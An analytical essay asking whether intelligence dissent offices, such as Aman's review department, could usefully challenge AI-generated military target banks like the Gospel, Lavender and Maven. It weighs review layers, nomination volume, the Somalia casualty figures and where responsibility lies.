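# Can intelligence dissent offices check machine-generated target banks?

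## What dissent offices do and how machines fill a target bank

A dissent office is a permanent unit inside an intelligence service whose job is to challenge the service's own conclusions. Israeli military intelligence has had one since the years after the 1973 war, and the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has had one since 2001. These offices developed to review estimates, which are written judgments on large questions, such as whether a neighbouring state intends to attack, along with the arguments for them. A service issues few important estimates, so a small group of experienced people can read them closely and argue against them.

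Armed forces keep a target bank, a stored list of people, buildings or equipment proposed or approved for attack. Each entry starts as a nomination, a proposal that nobody has yet approved for a strike. Analysts used to compile nominations largely by hand. Software now produces many of them, far faster than a small dissent office could read them. Some people think the existing checks on each strike are enough, and others think there are too many nominations for any challenge to work. A third group wants the office to challenge the system that generates nominations instead of individual entries, and a fourth wants to use other machines to make the challenges. Judging between these views requires knowing what a dissent office does and how a name or a building gets onto the list.

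### The Israeli review department

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, when most of the Israeli army was unready. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate (Aman) had considered war improbable almost until the attack. Its analysts reasoned that Egypt would not fight before it had aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and they took the troops massing along the Suez Canal for an exercise. On 21 November the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the country's chief justice. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, its brief covered the intelligence from the days before the war, how officials evaluated it and what they decided in response, and the army's deployment. Evaluation was the main problem, since much of the warning information had reached Aman and the analysts had explained it away.

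Aman founded its review department (*bakara* in Hebrew, also translated as "control" or "supervision") in response to that failure. The fullest account of it is *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, published by Maarachot, the Israeli army's publishing house. They trace three reforms to the 1973 war and the Agranat conclusions: the department, a type of document for circulating dissenting opinions, and deliberate rivalry between the research bodies of different services. They worked with internal Aman documents, and the head of Aman at the time supported publication. The book is well informed, and it is also an insiders' argument for keeping the department.

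Israel's dissent office is a permanent body that writes papers, but popular culture has added a legend, the "tenth man" rule. Sternberg and colleagues retell it as film lore. In a Hollywood zombie film, a Mossad agent explains that when nine Israeli advisers dismiss a danger, the tenth has to argue the other side.

The department's head answers to the head of Aman and so stands outside the research division whose estimates the department criticises. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of that division, wrote in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the department's memos go directly to the head of Aman and the main decision-makers. The value of this access depends on the head of Aman. *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's January 2024 review of the book for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, reports that the book describes a "high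 positive correlation" between the department's effectiveness and the trust between its head and the head of Aman, although Michael cites no measurement of it. He also reports that similar efforts in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, achieved little, as did attempts to create a single office for the whole intelligence community.

Accounts differ on whether the department is military or civilian, but as of 2023 it is best read as a civilian unit inside a military directorate, not an independent civilian watchdog. Colonels ran it for most of its history, and the 2023 book quotes one of them, Rani Peled, as department head. Yet Michael records a decision by Tamir Hayman, who left his post as head of Aman in 2021, to make it a civilian body. The Hebrew original of Michael's review, מיכאל (2023), in *קשה דרכה של הבקרה המודיעינית ופתלתלה, אך אין בלתה*, has only a single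 word for this, meaning roughly "its civilianisation", and does not discuss posts or ranks. Both versions of the review still place the department within Aman.

The department writes many dozens of papers a year, according to a footnote in *הבקרה דרך ארבעה סיפורים* ("Review through four stories"), a chapter of the book in which Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, all former members of the department, recount cases they took part in. This estimate is the closest thing to a published output figure. Only a few of the papers each year are formal devil's advocate papers. Under a procedure that the department issued in 2008, on the instructions of Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, the research division must answer these papers in writing and defend its view in a discussion chaired by the head of Aman or the head of the division. Ordinary review papers carry no such duty. There is not even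 a rough figure for the department's staff, but the chapters on methods and cases call it a small body and its cost negligible.

Even a formal duty to reply can go unmet. In August 2010, at Yadlin's own request, the department wrote a devil's advocate paper on Egypt. The research division expected power to pass from President Hosni Mubarak to a successor from within the existing leadership. The department argued that the security establishment did not want an inherited presidency, and that the public was already angry and the security services were suppressing that anger by force. According to Even and colleagues, the division neither circulated a response nor held the required discussion, although the department asked for a response. The head of the division's southern section did invite the department to brief his analysts on 17 January 2011, eight days before the uprising began.

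### Four ways to argue with an estimate

Any analyst can check assumptions or list rival hypotheses. In *מהי בקרה מודיעינית* ("What is intelligence review?"), the opening chapter of the Maarachot book, Sternberg and his co-authors write that the department's work is distinguished by the position it chooses to take in relation to the leading argument. They adopt and expand four positions from a 2017 article by two of the department's officers.

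| Way of working | Position towards the leading argument | Product | Direction of reasoning | Main quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Opposite | Complete thesis | General to particular | Creativity and imagination |
| Shadow analysis | Parallel | Complete thesis | Particular to general | Rigour |
| Alternative thinking | Different | Complete thesis | General to particular | Creativity and imagination |
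| Peer review | A closer look at the argument itself | Series of observations | Particular to general | Rigour |

A devil's advocate paper argues the opposite of the prevailing judgment. If the research division writes that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer, the paper must argue that Hamas does. Its writer gathers every observation and assumption that supports this thesis and ignores whatever contradicts it, as a lawyer does for a client. The writer need not believe the thesis, because the purpose is to give the decision-maker two complete cases to weigh.

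The department's best-known example concerns southern Lebanon, where Israeli troops held a strip of territory until 2000. Aman estimated that a withdrawal without Syrian agreement would bring more attacks, this time into Israel itself. In a paper dated 27 March 1998, the department asserted that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks, at least for some years. It argued that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had long wanted Israel out and would not risk bringing the army back. It also argued that Shiites in the south, on whose loyalty Hezbollah depended, wanted to rebuild, and that Syria would not sponsor attacks inside Israel if that meant retaliation on Syrian soil. Aman's leaders discussed this paper and a second one from May 1999 but kept their position. The papers were better received in the office of Prime Minister Ehud Barak, who pulled the army out in May 2000.

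Attacks on the border did decline between then and the 2006 war, and most of those that remained were in one disputed sector. The account by Even and colleagues is hardly neutral, and they warn that each of their stories is one side's testimony. But they cite Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the research division, who called the episode the department's great success.

In shadow analysis, also called "Team A and Team B", reviewers give their real opinion. They work from the same body of intelligence as the research division, try to know it nearly as well, and interpret it independently. Agreement between the two opinions gives the decision-maker more confidence, while disagreement shows everyone what needs discussing. The former reviewers who describe the method do not sort their case histories by method, but Syria in 2011 fits this description well. The research division judged in June that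 President Bashar al-Assad would probably not survive the revolt. In a series of papers that began on 28 March, the department reached the opposite view from its own reading of Syrian society. It judged that fear of chaos and sectarian killing would keep enough of the population behind him, and that the United States would not act to remove him. A year later the division replaced its forecast with a list of scenarios without probabilities. Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The former reviewers do not claim complete success, because Russian and Iranian intervention did much to keep him in power, and they concede that they may have been right partly for the wrong reasons.

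In alternative thinking, the department looks for the question that nobody has asked, rather than reversing or duplicating the leading argument. Some of the blind spots it finds concern things an organisation does not know that it knows, because no one has put together the reports in its files. In April 2003 Kashi, then teaching a course for naval intelligence staff, asked whether Hezbollah had weapons designed for use against the Israeli navy. The accepted answer was no, because no information pointed to any. Kashi reasoned instead that Iran made shore-to-ship missiles and had so far refused Hezbollah nothing, and that Hezbollah was very unlikely to turn them down. He concluded that either the collectors had missed something or the analysts had failed to understand what they held. He went back to the databases and found several reports, some pointing to the C-802, a long-range shore-to-ship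 missile. He wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers the next day and received no answer. On 14 July 2006 a C-802 struck the Israeli warship *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four of its crew.

In peer review, the fourth way, the reviewer works within the existing argument and notes where it is strong, weak or unclear, as a referee does for an academic journal. The reviewer need not claim that the conclusion is wrong. The closest example in the book comes from the second Palestinian uprising, which Aman's leadership held that Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, had deliberately started. Yossi Ben-Ari, then a reviewer, shut himself in a room for about a month, searched all the evidence for an order from Arafat and found none. He then went further than a strict peer reviewer would and declared the leadership's claim unfounded. Sternberg and colleagues leave open whether he had refuted the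 claim or the evidence for it had not been collected.

All four ways of working need a definite argument to dispute. A devil's advocate paper opens with a concise statement of the logic it will attack, and Sternberg and colleagues find that extracting this statement is often the hard part. Their example is an estimate that the probability of war "has risen" because of a risk of miscalculation. Because the estimate gives no level, it would be right whether or not war came. In such cases the reviewers have to reconstruct the argument from meeting summaries, slides and conversations before they can dispute it.

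The second limit is the small size of a dissent office. The same authors write that a small review body cannot cover every subject or keep up with events. If it covers too many fields, its papers carry less weight, and if it seldom publishes, people forget that it exists. Its expertise is also limited. When analysts in Aman's technical section came to suspect in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, the department wrongly judged Syrian activity to be at an early stage. The reactor was nearly finished when Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. Specialists inside the research division got it right, chiefly a major who had circulated the idea as a brainstorming paper because he was afraid of looking ridiculous.

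The department's work is also limited by subject, which bears directly on targets. Some heads of the department tried to extend its work to operations, intelligence collection and military planning. Sternberg and colleagues report that these heads struggled to establish legitimacy and professional quality in those areas. They think superiors could occasionally assign such work, mainly where it borders on research. *הבקרה בעידן המידע* ("Review in the information age"), Clarata Trager's chapter in the same book, places the department's traditional work in one part of the intelligence process, where it deals with nearly finished estimates about the enemy. Checking a target bank is some distance from that work.

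The CIA's counterpart, the Red Cell, has a looser brief. George Tenet, the agency's director, created it immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to tell him things others did not and to make senior people uncomfortable. Its members write short speculative papers, often built on a "what if" question. One that WikiLeaks published in 2010 considered what would follow if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Such a paper need not address an existing estimate, so it is closer to the Israelis' alternative thinking than to their devil's advocacy. The Red Cell has no publicly known equivalent of Aman's 2008 rule that obliges analysts to reply. Israeli officers have taken an interest in the Red Cell, and מבט מל"מ (2021), the journal of Israel's intelligence heritage centre, carried an article on it by a contributor from Aman identified only by an initial.

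### From sensor data to a strike

An intelligence service watching a city collects phone records, intercepted messages, drone video and device locations, some of which concern a man an army has never heard of. A computer needs measurable signs to use this material. Trager describes how analysts translate an intelligence question into what Israeli officers call signatures, expressions that a machine can look for in data. A computer cannot measure whether the man is a fighter, but it can measure how often his phone is near the phones of known fighters and how often he changes his number.

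A model then combines the signs into a score for how closely the case resembles the examples of targets the model learned from. A score of 85 out of 100 would mean an 85 per cent chance that the man is a fighter only if somebody had checked a large sample of people with such scores and found that about 85 in every hundred were fighters.

The threshold is the score at which the system passes a case on as a nomination. People set the threshold and can change it, which affects both the length of the list and the number of false positives, meaning nominated people or objects that are not in fact targets. Suppose that 50 men in a population of 1,000 are fighters. With a high threshold, the system might nominate 30 men, of whom 27 are fighters and 3 are not. With a lower one, it might nominate 60, of whom 45 are fighters and 15 are not. The list doubles and the false positives grow fivefold, but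 the number of fighters missed falls from 23 to 5. A commander short of targets mainly notices the fall in missed fighters. The error rate also depends on what the 15 false positives are divided by, since they make up 25 per cent of the list but only 1.6 per cent of the 950 men who are not fighters.

The generating system consists of the data, the model, the definition of a target, the threshold and the working rules around them. People then review each nomination individually. An analyst compares it with other sources, such as a recent intercept or an image of the house, and either drops it or writes it up for the target bank. A legal adviser considers whether the person or building is a lawful military objective, and whether the civilian harm planners expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander with authority for that level of risk then approves the strike,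 refuses it or asks for more information. If the commander approves, planners choose a weapon and a time, and the crew attacks.

In practice, forces merge these steps or change their order, and an entry can wait in the bank for months while the people in the house move out. An analyst or a lawyer may still catch a false positive among the nominations before it leads to a wrongful strike. How often they do depends on how much time they have and what they can see. A machine's nomination may also come without a written argument, which is the first thing a reviewer of estimates needs. It has a score and perhaps a list of the signs that raised it.

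### Gospel, Lavender and Maven

The Israeli system called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures for attack. On 2 November 2023 the Israeli army publicly described it as a tool that produces targets at a fast pace and passes recommendations to a human researcher. The most quoted figure for its output predates the Gaza war and comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff. He told the Israeli news site Ynet in the summer of 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, that its new machine produced 100 in a single day during the fighting of May 2021, and that the army attacked half of them. The figure of 100 is therefore a count of nominations rather than strikes, and it rests on the word of one retired general who was proud of the system.

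Two larger numbers from the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023 often appear beside his. In early November the army said its targeting directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza. It also said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Neither number separates the Gospel's share from that of analysts, older lists or troops calling in fire, so neither measures what the software produced.

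Lavender rates people. Most public knowledge of it comes from one investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said that Lavender draws on mass surveillance of Gaza's population and rates nearly everyone there from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The figure of 37,000 also comes from these officers. It is the largest number of people the system had marked as suspected militants at any one time in the early weeks of the war, not the number whom a commander approved for attack or the army killed. One officer said that the total kept changing with the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

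The army disputes the description. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied that it holds a list of operatives whom the army may attack, and said that an analyst examines every target independently. The officers recalled checks of about 20 seconds. Both sides could be describing Lavender accurately and still disagree about how people used it, because staff can treat a database as a list of nominations. No outside body has published an inspection of the system. The figure of 37,000 therefore rests on consistent testimony from several insiders, and the army has not confirmed it.

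The American Maven Smart System covers more of the chain. It descends from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that could find objects in drone video. Palantir builds the current platform, which combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and other data on one screen, marks objects such as vehicles or launchers, and lets staff nominate a marked object as a target and send the nomination on towards a unit that can fire. In February 2024 a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria earlier that month. Unusually, this figure counts strikes, but it does not show how many candidates the software put forward or how many of those the staff rejected.

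Other figures for Maven are less precise. People often say that it makes 1,000 target recommendations an hour. That figure closely matches a goal Emelia Probasco described in a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 sound targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This was a goal for the whole headquarters, including its people, and not a measure of the software's output. Probasco also reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

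Daily figures of 1,000 and, later, 5,000 targets also circulate, but their origin is less clear. A force can process 5,000 objects in a day without nominating all of them as targets, and it may lack the aircraft and munitions to strike those it does nominate. Until the Pentagon publishes counts for each stage, both figures are best taken as claims about capacity.

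## The case that existing review is enough

The Israeli and American armed forces both hold that people already check what the software proposes before anyone acts on it. The Israeli army calls its systems aids to analysts, so on its account a name in Lavender is only the start of an analyst's work. In an April 2024 reply to the Guardian, which had also published the officers' accounts of Lavender, the army said that an analyst examines every target independently. It added that its directives require analysts to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

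American officials emphasize review by commanders. Schuyler Moore, the Central Command official who told Bloomberg about the 85 strikes, said in the same interview that a person checks every step that involves AI. Critics describe the American rule similarly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute quoted in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, writes that commanders and operators should generally verify AI-generated targets independently, but that in practice they may defer to the software.

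The Israeli assurance is about analysis, and it is false if analysts do not really examine each target. The American assurance is about authority, so it can be true even if the commander who makes the final decision on a strike has not looked at the evidence for it.

### What each layer checks

Three kinds of people review a nomination. Staff also check it against a no-strike list of places the force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

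| Layer | Question | Error it should stop | What it mostly takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is this person or building what the nomination claims? | A false positive or an outdated address | The collected data |
| Legal adviser | Is it a lawful objective, and would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | An unlawful strike | The analyst's identification |
| Commander | Is the strike worth its risks now? | A lawful strike that is unwise or badly timed | The identification and the legal advice |
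| No-strike list | Is this a protected place? | A strike on a protected site that nobody recognised | That the register is complete and current |

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics who defend the process, say that Lavender and the Gospel belong only to its "very preliminary" part. Christopher Elliott summarises their account in *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article for the law blog Opinio Juris. They say the recommendations then go to a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them more carefully. Mimran adds that the lawyers and the commander sometimes reject a machine's proposal and send it back, but Elliott's summary gives no figure for how often this happens.

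A former military lawyer named Cox gave a fuller defence in a comment on Elliott's article. Cox had taken part in thousands of legal reviews of proposed targets, and wrote that on several occasions he had raised a concern that averted certain civilian casualties. But he denied that a lawyer must read every file. He thought it best for commanders and their staff to learn enough law to decide for themselves and bring him the doubtful cases. The amount of review depends on the kind of attack. A strike planned in advance gets a formal estimate of collateral damage, a strike at short notice gets a shortened one, and troops defending themselves need none, although the law of war applies to all three.

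This is good evidence that lawyers catch some errors, but it is one man's recollection, and he says the fighting he worked on in Afghanistan was far smaller in scale than the fighting in Gaza.

Elliott and Cox also disagree about how separate the layers should be. Mimran and Dahan describe another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, as both developing targets and analysing how to strike them. Elliott thinks intelligence staff should decide what counts as a target without pressure from the staff who will attack it, and that a tool which merges the two jobs removes a safeguard. Cox replies that the two staffs work together for good reason, and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. He may be right, but the more closely two staffs work together, the less one's agreement counts as an independent check on the other.

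Cox does not discuss dissent offices, but his reasoning easily extends to them. Few people can judge a nomination competently, and anyone the army assigns to argue against nominations could have been reviewing them instead. Mimran thought the command running the war in Gaza had at most about 50 lawyers on rotation. Delay can also do harm, because a rocket launcher can move and troops under fire cannot wait for a second opinion.

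Another reviewer would also catch fewer errors than the earlier ones did. Suppose that a batch of 1,000 nominations contains 80 false positives, and that each of three successive reviewers stops half of the false positives that reach them and no valid nominations. The first stops 40, the second 20 and the third 10. A fourth, equally good reviewer would read 930 nominations to stop 5.

The arithmetic assumes that every reviewer checks afresh whether the nomination is right, but the reviewers in the table divide the work. The lawyer relies on the analyst for the identification, and the commander relies on both. There may be only one full check of whether a man is a fighter, or two if the senior intelligence officers in the target room look again. If the last ten errors came from a wrong phone record in the file, a fourth reader with the same file wouldn't help much, but a challenger with other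 information might stop all ten.

### The wrong tool for the job

Someone can accept that the existing layers miss errors and still deny that a dissent office would catch them. Even and colleagues, themselves veterans of the review department, supply the argument. They begin their case histories with a question people keep asking, whether the department has been right often enough to prove its value. They consider the question mistaken because it treats review as a factual dispute that one side wins. If the small department reliably won such disputes, the obvious step would be to replace the whole research apparatus with it. They see its task as pointing to the exception and warning of serious failure, and its test as whether it changes how senior officers and analysts think.

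The book's epilogue, which Michael's INSS review quotes, also argues that the office succeeds because it "encourages competition over the interpretation". Analysts who expect a rival reading take more care over their own and have to show readers the assumptions it depends on. An office can therefore improve an estimate even when its own reading does not prevail.

Most false positives are errors of fact rather than interpretation. The man who carries the phone either belongs to an armed group or does not, and the way to find out is to check a second source or a newer image. Devil's advocacy is particularly unsuited to this because its writer deliberately ignores the evidence on the other side. If the office wrote such a case against every entry in a target bank, it would object to correct entries as well as wrong ones, so the existence of an objection would not help a commander tell them apart.

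The book's own stories do not quite fit the claim that the department never filtered errors. Kashi was verifying facts about Hezbollah's anti-ship missile, and Ben-Ari was doing the same for Arafat's supposed order. But Ben-Ari needed about a month to check one claim, and Kashi's finding changed nothing. The navy's researchers drafted a reply to Kashi in July 2003 but never sent it. According to Even and colleagues, they wrote that the navy already knew of the reports and that Iran had no reason to give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation. A dissent office can therefore find factual errors, but hardly as fast as a target bank fills.

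The former reviewers also return to accuracy when they discuss cost. They write that being right a few times is enough to repay the department's small cost. That is plausible for estimates, where one correct warning of war could be worth decades of salaries. With targets, a few correct objections may save the people in a few houses but leave the error rate among the thousands of other entries unchanged.

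On this argument, targeting needs verification. Staff would check a sample of nominations by other means and count the errors, then do the same after strikes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes the related point in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military studies collateral damage empirically. An army that rejects a dissent office on these grounds should be able to show its measurements.

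### Somalia before and after Maven

If the existing layers of review are enough, introducing targeting software should not increase civilian harm. Namir Shabibi (2026) tried to examine this in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, which records civilian harm from military strikes. The Intercept published the work the same day, 18 November, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

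Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi's study compares the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after it. Maven's software for recognising objects in video reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia that month, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the last row is calculated by dividing those figures.

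| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Strikes increased 2.4-fold and minimum deaths 3.2-fold. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The evidence for the increase in deaths per strike is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference between those rates could easily arise by chance.

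The death counts also depend on how Airwars treats local reports of varying quality. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the whole campaign since 2007, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that Airwars rated as fairly reported or that US forces confirmed. It gives 244 to 407 when it includes every local allegation. The study's two minimums add up to 104 for four years, more than the lower figure of 91 for the entire campaign, so Shabibi must have used either some of the weaker reports or a revised record. Much of the record before 2019 comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so a different organization seems to have taken over data collection during the second period, which could also have affected the count.

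The greatest difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. According to The Nation, the military could now attack anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, the Somali Islamist group, whereas earlier the person also had to threaten the United States. The Nation adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Bot Mutiny, citing the Intercept, adds that officials lower in the chain of command could approve strikes and that private contractors were used more widely. The looser rules covered all of the second period but only about nine months of the first. Splitting the first period at March 2017 would help separate their effect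 from Maven's.

Even that would not connect the software with any particular death. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms assisted is still classified, and his article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The military may not know either. Anna Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that the Department of War, when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

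So the study cannot show that Maven caused the increase. More strikes would be equally consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster and with the new rules. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, still holds, and it counts against the claim that the software protects civilians. If defenders of existing review blame the looser rules for the deaths, they are blaming a weakening of the review itself, since near certainty, interagency vetting and senior approval were all checks on a strike. That explanation implies that the checks mattered, and a president could remove some of them within months.

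The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which did not yet run the project in December 2017, told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which ran the strikes, had defended its record in 2019, after Amnesty International alleged that five strikes in 2017 and 2018 had killed 14 civilians. AFRICOM replied that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed none, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The Airwars archive now lists five civilian deaths that US forces have confirmed over the whole campaign. Official counts remain far below local reports, and checks before a strike can improve only if someone counts their failures afterwards.

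Results from 2017 may be a poor guide to current systems. Manson reports that the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had trained the first algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from there. The current Maven Smart System also does much more than that early software. Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

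### Responsibility without authority

Yagil Levy, a sociologist at the Open University of Israel who studies the army, argued in 2026 that responsibility stays with the person who approves the strike, while effective authority moves to the machine. His objection does not depend on casualty counts.

A commander could be responsible for a strike yet have little control over the choice of target. The commander signs the approval, and any inquiry into a wrongful strike would begin with that signature. But by then the software has selected which few of many thousands of people the staff will consider. The commander may refuse, but a refusal needs grounds, and most of the available grounds are in the file that the system helped to produce. The incentives also favor approval, because a commander who approves wrongly can point to the system and the analyst, while one who wrongly lets a fighter go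 can point only to personal judgment. If officers are right that some checks in Gaza lasted seconds, the approver had even less information on which to base a decision.

An attack in Syria in October 2019 illustrates the problem. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance covered the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and did not release the results of a second review.

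Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The commander judged it worth attacking, so a human made the final decision, as the official position requires, and on Barakat's account that decision was wrong. Yet he would have had no decision to make if the software had not singled out the vehicle. It is unknown whether he had other reasons to attack it. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

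Defenders can reply that approvers do refuse some targets, as Mimran says. A published refusal rate, with reasons, would largely settle whether approvers in Israel still have real authority. Kochavi said that the army attacked half of the 100 targets nominated each day in May 2021, but this does not settle the question, because commanders may have rejected the other half or the air force may have had no aircraft free.

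A better answer is that authority has moved to other people. As Marcus argues, people choose the software's criteria, the error rate they will accept and the number of civilian deaths they will tolerate, and they remain responsible for the outcome. Elliott reports that, according to officers who spoke to the press, Unit 8200, the army's signals and cyber-intelligence unit, set Lavender's criteria and widened them in the first weeks of the war. If so, Levy is right that the approver has lost authority, but the people who define a target and set the threshold have gained it. This answer supports the claim that humans remain in control, but it weakens the case for existing review, because the analyst, the lawyer and the commander examine nominations one at a time, and none of them is responsible for examining the threshold.

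## The case that scale defeats challenge

Israeli officers said Lavender's list peaked at 37,000 people. If one analyst in an army's dissent office spent an hour examining each person, the job would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 working years of 2,000 hours each. At 20 seconds per person, the pace the officers recalled, it would take about 206 hours, or a little over five 40-hour weeks. These calculations are illustrative, because no army has published how long its reviewers spend on a nomination.

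New nominations also keep arriving. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits its AI systems with roughly 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran. Ten reviewers spending four hours on each case would finish 20 in an eight-hour day, or 2 per cent of that total. Four hours is short for a dissent office, given that Ben-Ari spent about a month on one claim about Arafat.

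| Time per nomination | Cases one reviewer finishes in eight hours | Reviewers needed for 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 500 |

An office that reads 2 per cent of the nominations will find about 2 per cent of the errors, unless it knows which ones are more likely to be wrong. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, repeats the officers' claim that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate. If one nomination in ten were wrong, a day's 1,000 nominations would include 100 errors. Ten reviewers who checked 20 random cases between them would come across about two of those errors, and even if they stopped both, 98 would remain.

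A dissent office would be sensible to choose its cases more carefully, but it would still miss some mistaken nominations. With estimates, the office can choose mostly by importance, since everyone can see that a forecast of war deserves a second opinion. That would not have worked for Lavender's list, because most of the people on it were, according to the officers, of very low importance. The office could instead pick the nominations with the lowest scores, or those where planners expect the most civilian deaths. Either method would miss a driver who scored 95 because his phone really did spend weeks beside the phones of fighters.

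The workload is more manageable for an army than for a small office. A large army at war can find a hundred analysts, who could work through those 18 years in about nine weeks. If the officers' accounts are right, the 20 seconds therefore reflected how many people the army had assigned and how soon commanders wanted targets, as well as the length of the list.

Hiring a hundred more analysts would not create a dissent office, however. They could do the extra reading, but they would check files much as the existing analysts do. In the Maarachot book, Trager writes that the information age widens the resource gap between the review department and the organisation it reviews. The department now risks falling behind in technical skill as well as in reading and subject knowledge.

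### A score gives a challenger little to argue with

An estimate contains reasoning that a challenger can question. Aman's estimate before the 1973 war depended on Egypt's supposed need for long-range aircraft and missiles, so a challenger could ask whether Egypt might settle for less. The challenger could then easily propose that Egypt wanted a limited war in which it would cross the canal and hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of its air defences, which is close to what Egypt did.

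A nomination can contain much less information. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes in general terms how a model of this kind would give a likelihood of positive identification. One could summarise that output as a statement that a certain model has identified a certain militant with a certain percentage of confidence.

| | Estimate | Nomination |
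|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | Egypt will not attack this year | This man belongs to an armed group |
| Support | Assumptions and evidence in prose | A score, perhaps with a list of signs |
| Opposite thesis | Egypt will attack, for these reasons | He does not belong |
| Who held the reasoning | Analysts whom a reviewer can question | Possibly nobody |
| How people learn the answer | Events, usually in public | Often they never do |

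A challenger can answer an estimate with another argument that has its own assumptions and evidence, but the opposite of a target nomination is only a denial. The challenger can add an innocent explanation for each sign. For example, a man's phone was near fighters because he drives a taxi, and he changed his number because he bought a second-hand phone. But a fighter might also drive a taxi, and the challenger has no particular reason to prefer the innocent explanation in this case.

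The office also cannot easily tell which sign matters. Refuting the assumption about Egyptian aircraft would have invalidated the whole estimate, but a score may combine hundreds of signs, and refuting one might reduce it from 85 to 84, still well above the threshold. The office cannot know whether its objection makes a difference unless it can rerun the model without that sign.

When an estimate was vague or poorly argued, the review department could still reconstruct the argument because somebody in the research division had a reason for the judgment. With a machine-generated score, there may be nobody to ask. Trager illustrates the difference with a study by the sociologist Jenna Burrell of software that reads handwritten numerals. People recognise an 8 by its loops and lines, while the software compares the darkness of pixels with the pattern expected for each numeral. Both may arrive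 at 8, but the software's method gives a human reader little to agree or disagree with.

Trager also expects some officers to present a machine's figure because it looks objective, even if they cannot explain how the machine reached it or why it supports one hypothesis over another. She thinks reviewers can still challenge such results by examining whether the data were reliable and whether somebody translated the intelligence question properly into measurable signs. But these checks concern how the system treats everybody, so a commander would rarely learn anything new from them about one particular man.

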